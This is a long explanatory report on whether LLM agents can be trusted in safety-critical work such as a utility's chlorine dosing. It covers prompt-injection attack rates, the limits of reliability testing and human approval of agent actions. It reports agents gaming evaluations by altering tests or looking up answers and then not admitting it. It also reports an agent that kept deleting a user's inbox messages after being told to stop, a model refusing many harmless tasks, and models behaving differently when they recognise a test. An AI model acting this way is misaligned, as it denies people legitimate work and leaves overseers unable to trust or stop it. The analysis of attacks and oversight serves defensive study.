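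Both companies also used attacks collected in Gray Swan's contests. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra. These figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used 1,810 from a longer period. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both companies' cards, was 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's.

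### A stronger attacker in November 2026

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, published in November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) examined whether such scores meant that the problem was nearly solved. Fewer than 1% of attacks reused from the human contests succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers replaced the human attackers with cooperating AI agents that could make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

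They built 100 scenarios in which an agent does an ordinary job and the attacker wants it to make one unrelated tool call. A success required the right tool and almost exactly the right values. These are the shares of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt:

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
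|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

Argon, Google's newest model, seemed fully resistant to the weaker attacker, but the strongest attacker succeeded in a third of the scenarios. The last three models in the table resisted almost no attacks. Their weights are openly available, so a utility that wanted to keep its data on its own computers might choose one of them.

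The test has limits. Google's models ran without the filters that normally protect them, and the team did not test Claude or GPT models as targets. The unrelated tool calls were also mostly harmless, and a model might have refused a plainly malicious one. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless calls to separate a model's ability to ignore planted instructions from its knowledge of what looks dangerous. This makes the test more relevant to the utility, because a request to propose the lowest permitted chlorine dose also looks harmless.

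A smaller comparison did include Google's filters. With 25 attempts per scenario, the attackers succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the weaker models in the table. An existing public attack tool succeeded in 2.

### Why a low rate may not be low enough

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. By the formula given earlier for guardrails, 100 independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker could send the utility 100 emails in a few months. Real attempts are not independent, and published results show how far the formula can be from the truth:

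| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, writing code | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The last row uses Anthropic's card, in which 13 of the 40 scenarios were broken.

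The measured values are lower because success rates differ between situations, which an average hides. An overall rate of 1% could mean that an attack succeeds every time in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others, so repeating it in one of the other 99 would achieve nothing. An owner cannot tell from the average which kind of scenario its agent is in.

Besides learning as they go, attackers can practise on their own copy of a commercial model, where the victim doesn't see their failed attempts, although they may have to guess the victim's instructions and tools. They can also reuse a successful attack. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. A thousand utilities with the same agent could therefore all be vulnerable to the same email, whereas a phishing message that deceives one employee may not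 deceive the next.

### Repairing the flaw or raising the price

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no defence of this kind is likely to remove the flaw. Web developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which separate the database command from the user's text, as in the billing program described earlier. An LLM has no such separation, and he regards training, marking and filtering as attempts to add one on top.

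He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises owners to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for an LLM. He also recommends a rule from an exchange between Willison and another developer, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, after opening a contractor's email, the utility's agent could do only what the contractor could do directly.

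The history of SQL injection also suggests a remedy would take time to spread. Attackers used the technique in the 1990s, and by David C's account it peaked around 2010, before a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. Even if a developer found an equivalent remedy for LLMs tomorrow, critical systems with older models would remain exposed until their owners replaced those models.

The opposing case is that owners do not need a perfect model. Employees can fall for phishing too, and companies manage that risk with training, filters and limits on what each person can do. If developers keep reducing attack success rates as quickly as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, attackers may find it easier to deceive the operator or steal a password. Layers of defence make attacks harder still. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that in a September 2025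 contest with 217 active players, about 98% solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the final one, which had several layers of defence. Attackers may also need to refine their attacks on the real system, and David C notes that failed tool calls can reveal these attempts.

The cost argument is persuasive for an office assistant that drafts memos, because an attacker has little to gain and the company can correct most of the damage. The argument is weaker for chlorine dosing, where an attacker may be a government with a large budget and a single successful attack can injure people. The November test also suggests that the cost of an attack can fall again. The share of scenarios in which an unchanged Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way within 150 attempts rose from 24% with the first attacker to 66% with the second. A utility that keeps one model in service for years, perhaps because a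 regulator has approved that version, should expect its resistance to decline as attackers obtain better models.

On present evidence, training is worth having as one layer of protection, but it does not justify removing the independent checks on dangerous actions.

### What would settle the dispute

David C's argument would no longer be convincing if somebody built a language model that received instructions and data through separate routes, and could explain why no wording in the data would ever be treated as an instruction. Such a model would be the equivalent of a parameterised query. Test scores alone could not establish this separation because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, a good result means only that the evaluation failed to prove the defence broken.

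The cost argument needs a different kind of evidence. A developer could freeze an agent and its filters, give attackers full details of the defences, and, over two years, let each new generation of attacking models try to break it. If the share of broken scenarios stayed close to zero while the attackers improved, owners could start to rely on the model's resistance for more serious work. The test would also have to record the money and time each success took, because the number of attempts alone does not show whether an attacker would bother.

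Existing contests do not measure this trend. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's contest between late 2025 and August 2026, but the organisers planned new scenarios and the latest models for each round, so the results do not track one unchanged system over time. It also describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on production agents, which combine a model with the software customers use around it. That contest should give a more realistic attack success rate for 2026. Repeating it a year later against the same versions would show whether their resistance had lasted.

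## Can testing show that failures are rare enough?

To include its agent in a safety case, the water utility needs to know how often the agent fails, and it can't learn that from a list of attacks the agent resisted. The earlier overdose calculation, for example, allowed the automatic shutdown to fail once in every 200 times the plant needs it. The obvious way to check such a figure is to run the system many times and count the failures. The rarer the failures have to be, the more runs this takes.

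### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* every time, and one trial has no effect on the next. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

A bad system can get through a short test by luck. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of this, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

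Taking natural logarithms gives *n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05*, which is about −3. When *p* is small, *ln(1 − p)* is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3/n*

After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The true rate may be far lower, but the test gives no evidence of that.

To show that fewer than one in 1,000 of the agent's proposals is dangerous, the utility needs 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 trials with no dangerous proposals. At 20 proposals a day, that takes five months. If one proposal is dangerous, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and the utility needs about 4,700 trials in total.

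For equipment that runs continuously, engineers measure failures per hour. To show that a system fails less than once per 10 million hours, they need to test it for about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years, without a failure. Running a thousand identical copies at once could shorten the test to 3.4 years, but by then the developer would have replaced the model several times.

### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

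Two papers from 1993 explained this limit for ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli started from an aviation target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

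Repairing faults during testing does not help enough. In data used by Butler and Finelli, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing finds the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones. In one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

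If two programs each fail once in 1,000 times, using one to check the other reduces failures to one in a million only if they fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder for every version. Two LLMs that learned from much the same text probably also fail on some of the same inputs. An owner who uses one to check the other would have to measure how often they fail together, which takes as many trials as before.

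Slow systems are a partial exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could confirm the aviation target in about 16 months. The chlorine agent is also slow. One dangerous proposal per 10 million hours is about one in 8 million proposals, so the utility would need 25 million clean trials. If 1,000 copies of the agent each completed a trial every ten seconds, they would finish in about three days. It would be harder to find 25 million different, realistic situations and determine the right dose for each. A person who judged one every minute would need almost 48 years without a break.

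#### What a good record adds

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that if somebody knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, they should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours before it fails. To claim even odds of a million hours after such a short test, an engineer would need other grounds for believing almost as much before the test began.

A short specification and readable code could supply such grounds for the chlorine shutdown, but an LLM has neither. Official practice has not fully resolved the problem even for ordinary software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its highest safety integrity level, although another part of the standard recognises that such reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

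### Why the sums are optimistic for generative AI

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials resemble real use, that nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure, and that the system stays the same. Generative AI makes all three assumptions hard to satisfy. Unlike a pump, it may also behave differently because it is being tested.

#### Test inputs differ from real ones

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a reliability figure applies only to the environment in which testers obtained it. Five months without a failure at the utility might include no flood, no broken sensor and no new contractor who reports in a different format. The trials would also not be fully independent, because 3,000 routine messages about the same few sensors may cover only a few dozen different situations. Running one message 3,000 times would show only how the model's randomness affects its answer to that message.

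LLMs make this worse because small changes in wording can affect the results. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that current security evaluations of agents can be sensitive to minor changes in meaning, vary by scenario and only partly capture real conditions. They recommend testing agents with different tools and levels of autonomy and access, including in cases outside the model's usual training conditions.

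#### Attackers choose their inputs

Suppose one email in 10 million would make the agent propose a dangerous dose. A test of 3,000 ordinary emails would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that email can send it on purpose, and the agent would then fail almost every time. The 3/*n* rule covers random events such as sensor faults, so a utility needs separate evidence about deliberate attacks. Red-teaming competitions provide some, but their attack success rates depend on the participants' skill and effort.

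#### The model changes

When a developer repairs a fault, the repair can introduce a new one. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to be confident in a repair is to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. A new LLM version changes much more than a repair does, so the utility's 3,000 clean trials of the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

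The supplier's record helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* and nobody has other information, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at

*(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)*

After ten good versions, the estimated chance that the next one falls short is 1 in 12. The paper considers even this estimate optimistic, because it treats every new project as similar to the earlier ones.

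#### Models may recognise a test

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that LLM-based agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. They suggest this can happen without any hidden plan, because developers optimise agents to do well on important tests and the agents adapt to situations that look like tests. An agent may adapt in this way even when no evaluation is running.

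Since 2025, developers have reported models writing in their reasoning that a task looked like a test. Test environments often contain clues, such as invented company names or files that are too tidy. Models can also guess wrongly, as Anthropic's did in the malicious package incident. Claude Fable 5 may also have refused so many harmless tasks in the benchmark mentioned earlier because it suspected a test. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look safer or less useful than it would be in service.

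Most of this evidence comes from deliberately awkward scenarios, and it does not show how often an office or plant agent would behave differently during tests. But it does make a test without failures weaker evidence that failures are rare. If the utility's agent recognised 90% of the 3,000 trials as tests and was more careful in them, only 300 trials would show its ordinary behaviour. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, and the utility would not know which 300 trials to count.

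### Who tests models, and who can stop a deployment?

Several bodies test AI models, with different purposes and powers:

| Tester | What it tests | Who sees the results | Can it block a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities, safeguards, and behaviour such as cheating | Government and developers; the public when the institute publishes | No |
| CAISSI | Abilities that could threaten US national security, and weaknesses in foreign models | Government and developers; the public for some assessments | No |
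| NIST's testbed | Performance on set tasks with withheld data | The public, through a leaderboard | No |
| Developers | Abilities, errors, resistance to attack and harmful behaviour | The developer; the public for whatever the system card includes | Yes, for its own model |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever their access allows, such as loss of human control | The developer, and often the public | No |

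#### The government institutes

CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it made the first of these with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards, or none, so that evaluators can see the model's full abilities. This is a sensible way to judge what an attacker might do with a model, but a utility can learn little from it about the product it would buy.

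The tests also cover subjects far removed from running a waterworks. In July, CAISSI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on cyber abilities such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results with 95% confidence intervals, which many published scores lack. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISSI asked in November for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the help that a model gives people beyond what they already know.

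CAISSI's tests can show that a developer has overstated what its model can do. DeepSeek presented its V4 Pro model as roughly equal to recent American ones, but CAISSI's private tests put it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISSI probably has a political agenda. CAISSI reported a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an independent index showed a fairly steady one. Keeping test questions private makes it harder for developers to prepare their models for them, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

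Neither institute licenses models, and NIST's list of CAISSI's tasks includes no power to stop a release. The British institute depends largely on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models. Once a model's weights are openly available, evaluators can test it without permission, as CAISSI could with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but anyone else can download it too.

#### A testbed with withheld data

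In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations submit a task and unpublished data, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests where neither side can copy the other's material. This prevents the common problem of a model scoring well because its training text contained the answers. NIST (2026) plans a public leaderboard showing each model's name, its score and the score's uncertainty.

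AITE began with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the tests cover quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos. In the current phase, NIST will accept very few new tasks, though it hopes eventually to have hundreds. NIST does not endorse any product and warns against expecting similar performance on new tasks.

The scheme could still be useful to water companies. An industry body could submit old sensor readings and maintenance emails, with doses that engineers had agreed on, and learn how leading models performed. A small utility could not easily arrange this alone. NIST considers it essential to a meaningful test that the data reflect the actual application.

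#### Developers and outside evaluators

Developers test their models in more detail than anyone else and have the clearest power to withhold a model from release. But they also choose which tests to run and what to include in the system card, and they have a commercial reason to release the model. Outside evaluators reduce this conflict of interest but depend on the developer for access, as METR did in its inquiry into the July attack.

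These evaluators tend to focus on the dangers of very capable models. Apollo Research, for instance, aims to detect whether models can evade standard safety evaluations. A utility could use its results to judge how far to trust the other tests in a system card, but not to find out whether an agent misreads a chlorine report. The decision about that agent remains with the utility and any water regulator with the authority to intervene.

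### Testing the model or testing the system?

A model test gives the LLM questions or tasks. A system test also covers the owner's instructions, tools, permissions, filters, operator, fixed limits and back-up procedure. The two can give opposite results. A model that sometimes misreads a hand test may be acceptable if the plant compares every reading with a second sensor. Conversely, software that mixes up two units of measurement when passing on the model's answer may cause an overdose, even if the model reads every report correctly.

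The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners think examining an agent's components separately is not enough, because security risks often come from interactions. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe interactions, including those that occur when every part works as designed. Analysts draw the system as a set of control loops and ask when each action would be dangerous. For example, the command "raise the dose" is unsafe if the low reading comes from a dirty sensor, or if the command arrives twice or an hour late. Analysts then turn each dangerous condition into a test case for the whole system.

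The utility needs the system test because published model results cannot show how often chlorine overdoses would occur. It can use those results to choose which products to try and to reject poor ones.

Even after a perfect trial, the utility would need a better shutdown, tighter limits on the dose, or both. Five months without a dangerous proposal cannot rule out a rate of one in 1,000, or about seven a year. If the operator misses one in ten of these and the shutdown fails one time in 200, the town could have an overdose about every 270 years, compared with the utility's target of one every 20,000 years. This calculation assumes that the operator and the shutdown fail independently of the agent.

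The shutdown itself is easier to test. It doesn't process email, and it changes only when the utility changes it. Engineers can define simulated emergencies from the chlorine level, the flow and the state of the valve, and about 600 of them without a failure would show that the shutdown's logic fails less than once in 200 times. They would still need separate evidence about sensors and valves, which wear out.

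### Faults in the tests themselves

Evaluators also make mistakes, and some tests reward the wrong behaviour. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems taken from real software. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the set. In at least 59.4% of them, the automatic check rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, not counting any faults in the problems left unexamined. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

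A check that rejects good answers makes a model look worse than it is, while leaked answers make it look better. These faults need not cancel out, because one model may have seen more of the answers than another. When a buyer compares two products, a gap of a few percentage points could come from these faults rather than from a difference in ability.

Agents can also score points without doing the task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, NIST says that a scoring method has to measure what the evaluator intended and be hard for the model to game. This is especially difficult when the agent can run code or use the internet. CAISI built a tool to search the records of its own past evaluations and found agents that had looked up solutions online. METR had earlier seen models alter the tests or the scoring code. According to CyberScoop, the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that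 every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit this when asked.

At the utility, an agent with access to the file of correct doses could likewise score perfectly without reading any emails. Testers can prevent this by keeping answers and scoring software out of the agent's reach, and detect it by reading a sample of the logs as well as the final scores.

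Keeping test questions private addresses the problem of leaked answers. The data for DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI produced with CAISSI, is private for this reason, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But privacy doesn't correct errors in an answer key, and it may delay their discovery because fewer people can check the key. OpenAI, for example, could audit SWE-bench Verified because the problems were public.

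### What testing can still do

Defenders of testing can accept all of this and reply that testing has uses besides certification. It can easily show that a system is unsafe, even when it cannot prove the system safe. If the agent proposes a dangerous dose on the fifth trial, the utility has learned something important from very little testing. Butler and Finelli similarly argue that software reliability experiments can refute an assumption about very rare failures but never confirm it.

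Comparing systems also takes far fewer trials than certifying one. If two models handle the same 1,000 past cases and one makes 40 dangerous proposals while the other makes 10, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The utility should choose the second, though it still doesn't know how either would perform over the next 10 million hours.

Evidence from real use can add to these tests, in different ways.

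#### Trial running beside the old system

In the trial suggested earlier, the agent proposes doses while the existing rule runs the pump. The trial uses the plant's own emails and readings instead of invented test cases, and it makes the agent less likely to behave as it would in a test.

The trial provides less evidence about consequences. If the agent and the rule disagree, an engineer has to work out which was right, because the plant never applied the agent's dose. The trial also does not show how operators would treat the agent's advice once they depended on it. Attackers have little to gain from deceiving an agent that controls nothing, so the utility has to insert hostile messages itself and count those results separately.

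#### Monitoring after deployment

Monitoring can reveal failures that testers did not anticipate, as well as changes such as a new reporting format or a model update. Besides the logs described earlier, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want operators to flag differences between what an agent says it will do and what it does. They add that a drop in performance can be a sign that somebody has compromised the agent.

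Many owners together can gather far more evidence than one. If 1,000 utilities used the same system for a year without a dangerous proposal, they would have almost 9 million hours of failure-free operation. That would support an upper limit of about one failure in 3 million hours, provided that all the utilities reported honestly, could recognise a dangerous proposal, and ran the same version under similar conditions.

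Such records can still mislead. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Likewise, a year without failures at 1,000 utilities would be weak evidence that no single email could work against all of them. Monitoring also finds some failures only after they have reached the public, so it needs a fallback that acts faster than the harm spreads.

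#### Staged release

A staged release limits the damage from failures while the utility gathers evidence. The utility might first set the controller to reject any change from the agent larger than 0.1 milligrams per litre, then raise that limit.

The 3/*n* rule can make each decision to widen what the agent is allowed to do less arbitrary. Before the trial, the utility could decide that the agent needs 3,000 clean proposals to move up a stage and that any dangerous proposal sends it back. The count has to restart whenever the supplier replaces the model. It also has to restart at each stage, because a clean record on 3,000 small changes is little evidence that the agent will handle a large one safely.

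A utility can go back to an earlier arrangement only if that arrangement still exists. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions that an owner can restore when an agent becomes unpredictable. A utility that rents its model should therefore get the supplier's agreement to keep the old version available, and should keep the ordinary dosing rule working in case the supplier does not.

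## Does human approval catch the errors?

The water utility calculations so far assume that the operator misses one dangerous proposal in ten. Much depends on that figure, because nearly every standard relies on a person to approve or override what the AI proposes. CISA and its partners want a human in the loop where AI controls equipment, Meta's Rule of Two calls for supervision of the riskiest agents, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. None of them specifies what share of errors the person must catch.

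### Approving, supervising and reviewing

"Human oversight" can mean approving each action before it happens, supervising the agent with the power to stop it, or reviewing its work afterwards. Each role needs time, information, skill and authority:

| Need | Approving each action | Supervising with the power to stop | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough for every request, however many arrive | Enough between the first sign of trouble and the harm | Enough before the harm becomes permanent |
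| Information | What the action will do, and evidence that does not come from the agent | A live view of the process, with alarms that work without the agent | Complete logs that the agent cannot alter |
| Skill | Judging one proposal | Recognising a fault and running the process by hand | Finding an error in work that looks finished |
| Authority | To refuse, even if that causes delay | To stop the agent by means it cannot ignore | To reverse the action and restrict the agent |

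People often combine oversight roles. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers also set limits in advance and plan the work with the agent. Some took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

Owners can easily overestimate their power to stop an agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A typed order may not stop a model, so a supervisor needs a switch outside the model, such as one that cancels the agent's credentials.

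*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone and have to oversee it while it runs. Reviewing afterwards suits drafts and other work that can wait, but at the utility, a review the next morning would be too late because the town would already have drunk the water.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong.

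By the time operators have to take over, they may have lost the skill to control the process. Someone who has only watched a process for months may overcorrect and make it oscillate. Knowledge of how a plant behaves also fades without use. Even a skilled operator needs to know the plant's current state, and operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over within seconds can act only on minimal information.

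Watching for rare faults is no easier. According to the vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Having them write down the readings helps little, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She also calls the monitor's task impossible when a computer has replaced human judgement because that judgement was not good enough. The monitor then has no sound basis for rejecting any of the computer's decisions.

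That last argument applies only partly to the chlorine agent, because an operator can check a dose against a formula and a second sensor, but the arguments about skill and attention apply in full. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, which an LLM rarely does.

Her remedies include a period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown for faults that develop within seconds. The most successful automation may need the most operator training, because it gives operators the least practice. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) replies that engineers too often treat human variability as a liability, even though few safety measures would work without it. For instance, an operator might notice that a contractor has never before reported a fault on a Sunday.

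### Physicians who check an LLM's advice

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Around 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

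The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed AI advice is worse than none. The advice also contained errors in half of the cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied when physicians defer to an LLM. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an LLM's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

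When a physician's first answer was right and the LLM's was wrong, physicians who judged that no source supported the LLM kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source did support it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the LLM's citations at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the utility's agent also gives a reason with every proposal, and an operator may be less likely to reject a wrong proposal when the reason looks well supported.

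Experience reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study of 27 radiologists who received suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

### Users who approve an agent's requests

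Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid professional testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

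Anthropic was arguing for replacing approvals with that check. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so people may do better with their own files. But smaller observations also suggest that people miss errors. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports that in 14 programming sessions with AI assistants, only two developers noticed security flaws that nobody had pointed out.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The drop during long sessions is better evidence of fatigue. In addition, 62% of users have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer.

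In Yan's study, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Yan assigned most participants at random but later added people to one group to even out the group sizes.

| Arrangement | Requests shown, on average | Unrequested actions blocked |
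|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approves some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own standing rules decide or ask | 10.9 | About 40% |

The standing rules did worst because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these actions were harmless, such as a call to confirm a flight, so the figures do not measure how well people catch dangerous ones. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people, likewise found that users often did not notice their own lapses in oversight.

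### The arithmetic of 200 requests a day

Suppose the utility also lets its agent open work orders, change sensor settings and buy parts. If the agent then makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, it makes one harmful request every five days on average. A reviewer who catches 70% of harmful requests would miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 a day, or one about every 17 days. At the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured, the reviewer would miss one about every six days. Spending two minutes on each request would also take the reviewer 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, nearly a whole shift.

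The utility could instead send only high-risk requests for approval. If *h* is the number of harmful requests a day, *s* the share of them that the sorting rule sends to the reviewer, and *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, then

*harmful requests that get through per day = h × (1 − s × c)*

Assume that the rule selects ten requests a day and that these include 90% of the harmful ones:

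| Requests reviewed per day | Harmful requests the reviewer sees | Share of those the reviewer catches | One gets through about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 70% | 17 days |
| 10 | 90% | 70% | 14 days |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 34 days |
| 10 | 90% | 100% | 50 days |

If the reviewer is no more careful than before, the change leaves the utility slightly worse off, because some harmful requests now bypass review. The reviewer has to catch at least 78% of harmful requests for the utility to be no worse off than before. That is plausible with 40 minutes per request instead of two, but the utility would have to measure it.

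These calculations treat all harmful requests alike. If the rule lets only actions that the utility can reverse skip review, the harmful requests that skip it will do less damage. The rule should also select requests for review by the action itself, for example any change to a dose, because a deceived agent could describe a dangerous request as routine.

### Attempts to improve the checking

A human reviewer adds little to an automatic check if both miss the same requests. If a check in front of the reviewer stopped 89% of harmful requests and the reviewer independently caught 70% of the rest, one would get through about every 150 days. But Anthropic's testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check had allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person adds more by knowing something that the software does not,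 such as which contractor is on site that day.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to direct physicians' attention to doubtful advice in a trial with 72 participants. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* again used six cases, three with planted errors. Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three LLMs of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the gain could be quite small. The rating would also miss errors that all the models share.

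*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### When approval works

Defenders of human approval can point out that most of these failures occurred under conditions a sensible owner would avoid. They claim that approval works when decisions are few, slow, reversible and well explained.

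Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its agent presents but only 3% of single permission requests. The difference suggests that people look harder at a whole plan than at one command in a long series, although users may also reject a plan as a matter of taste. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

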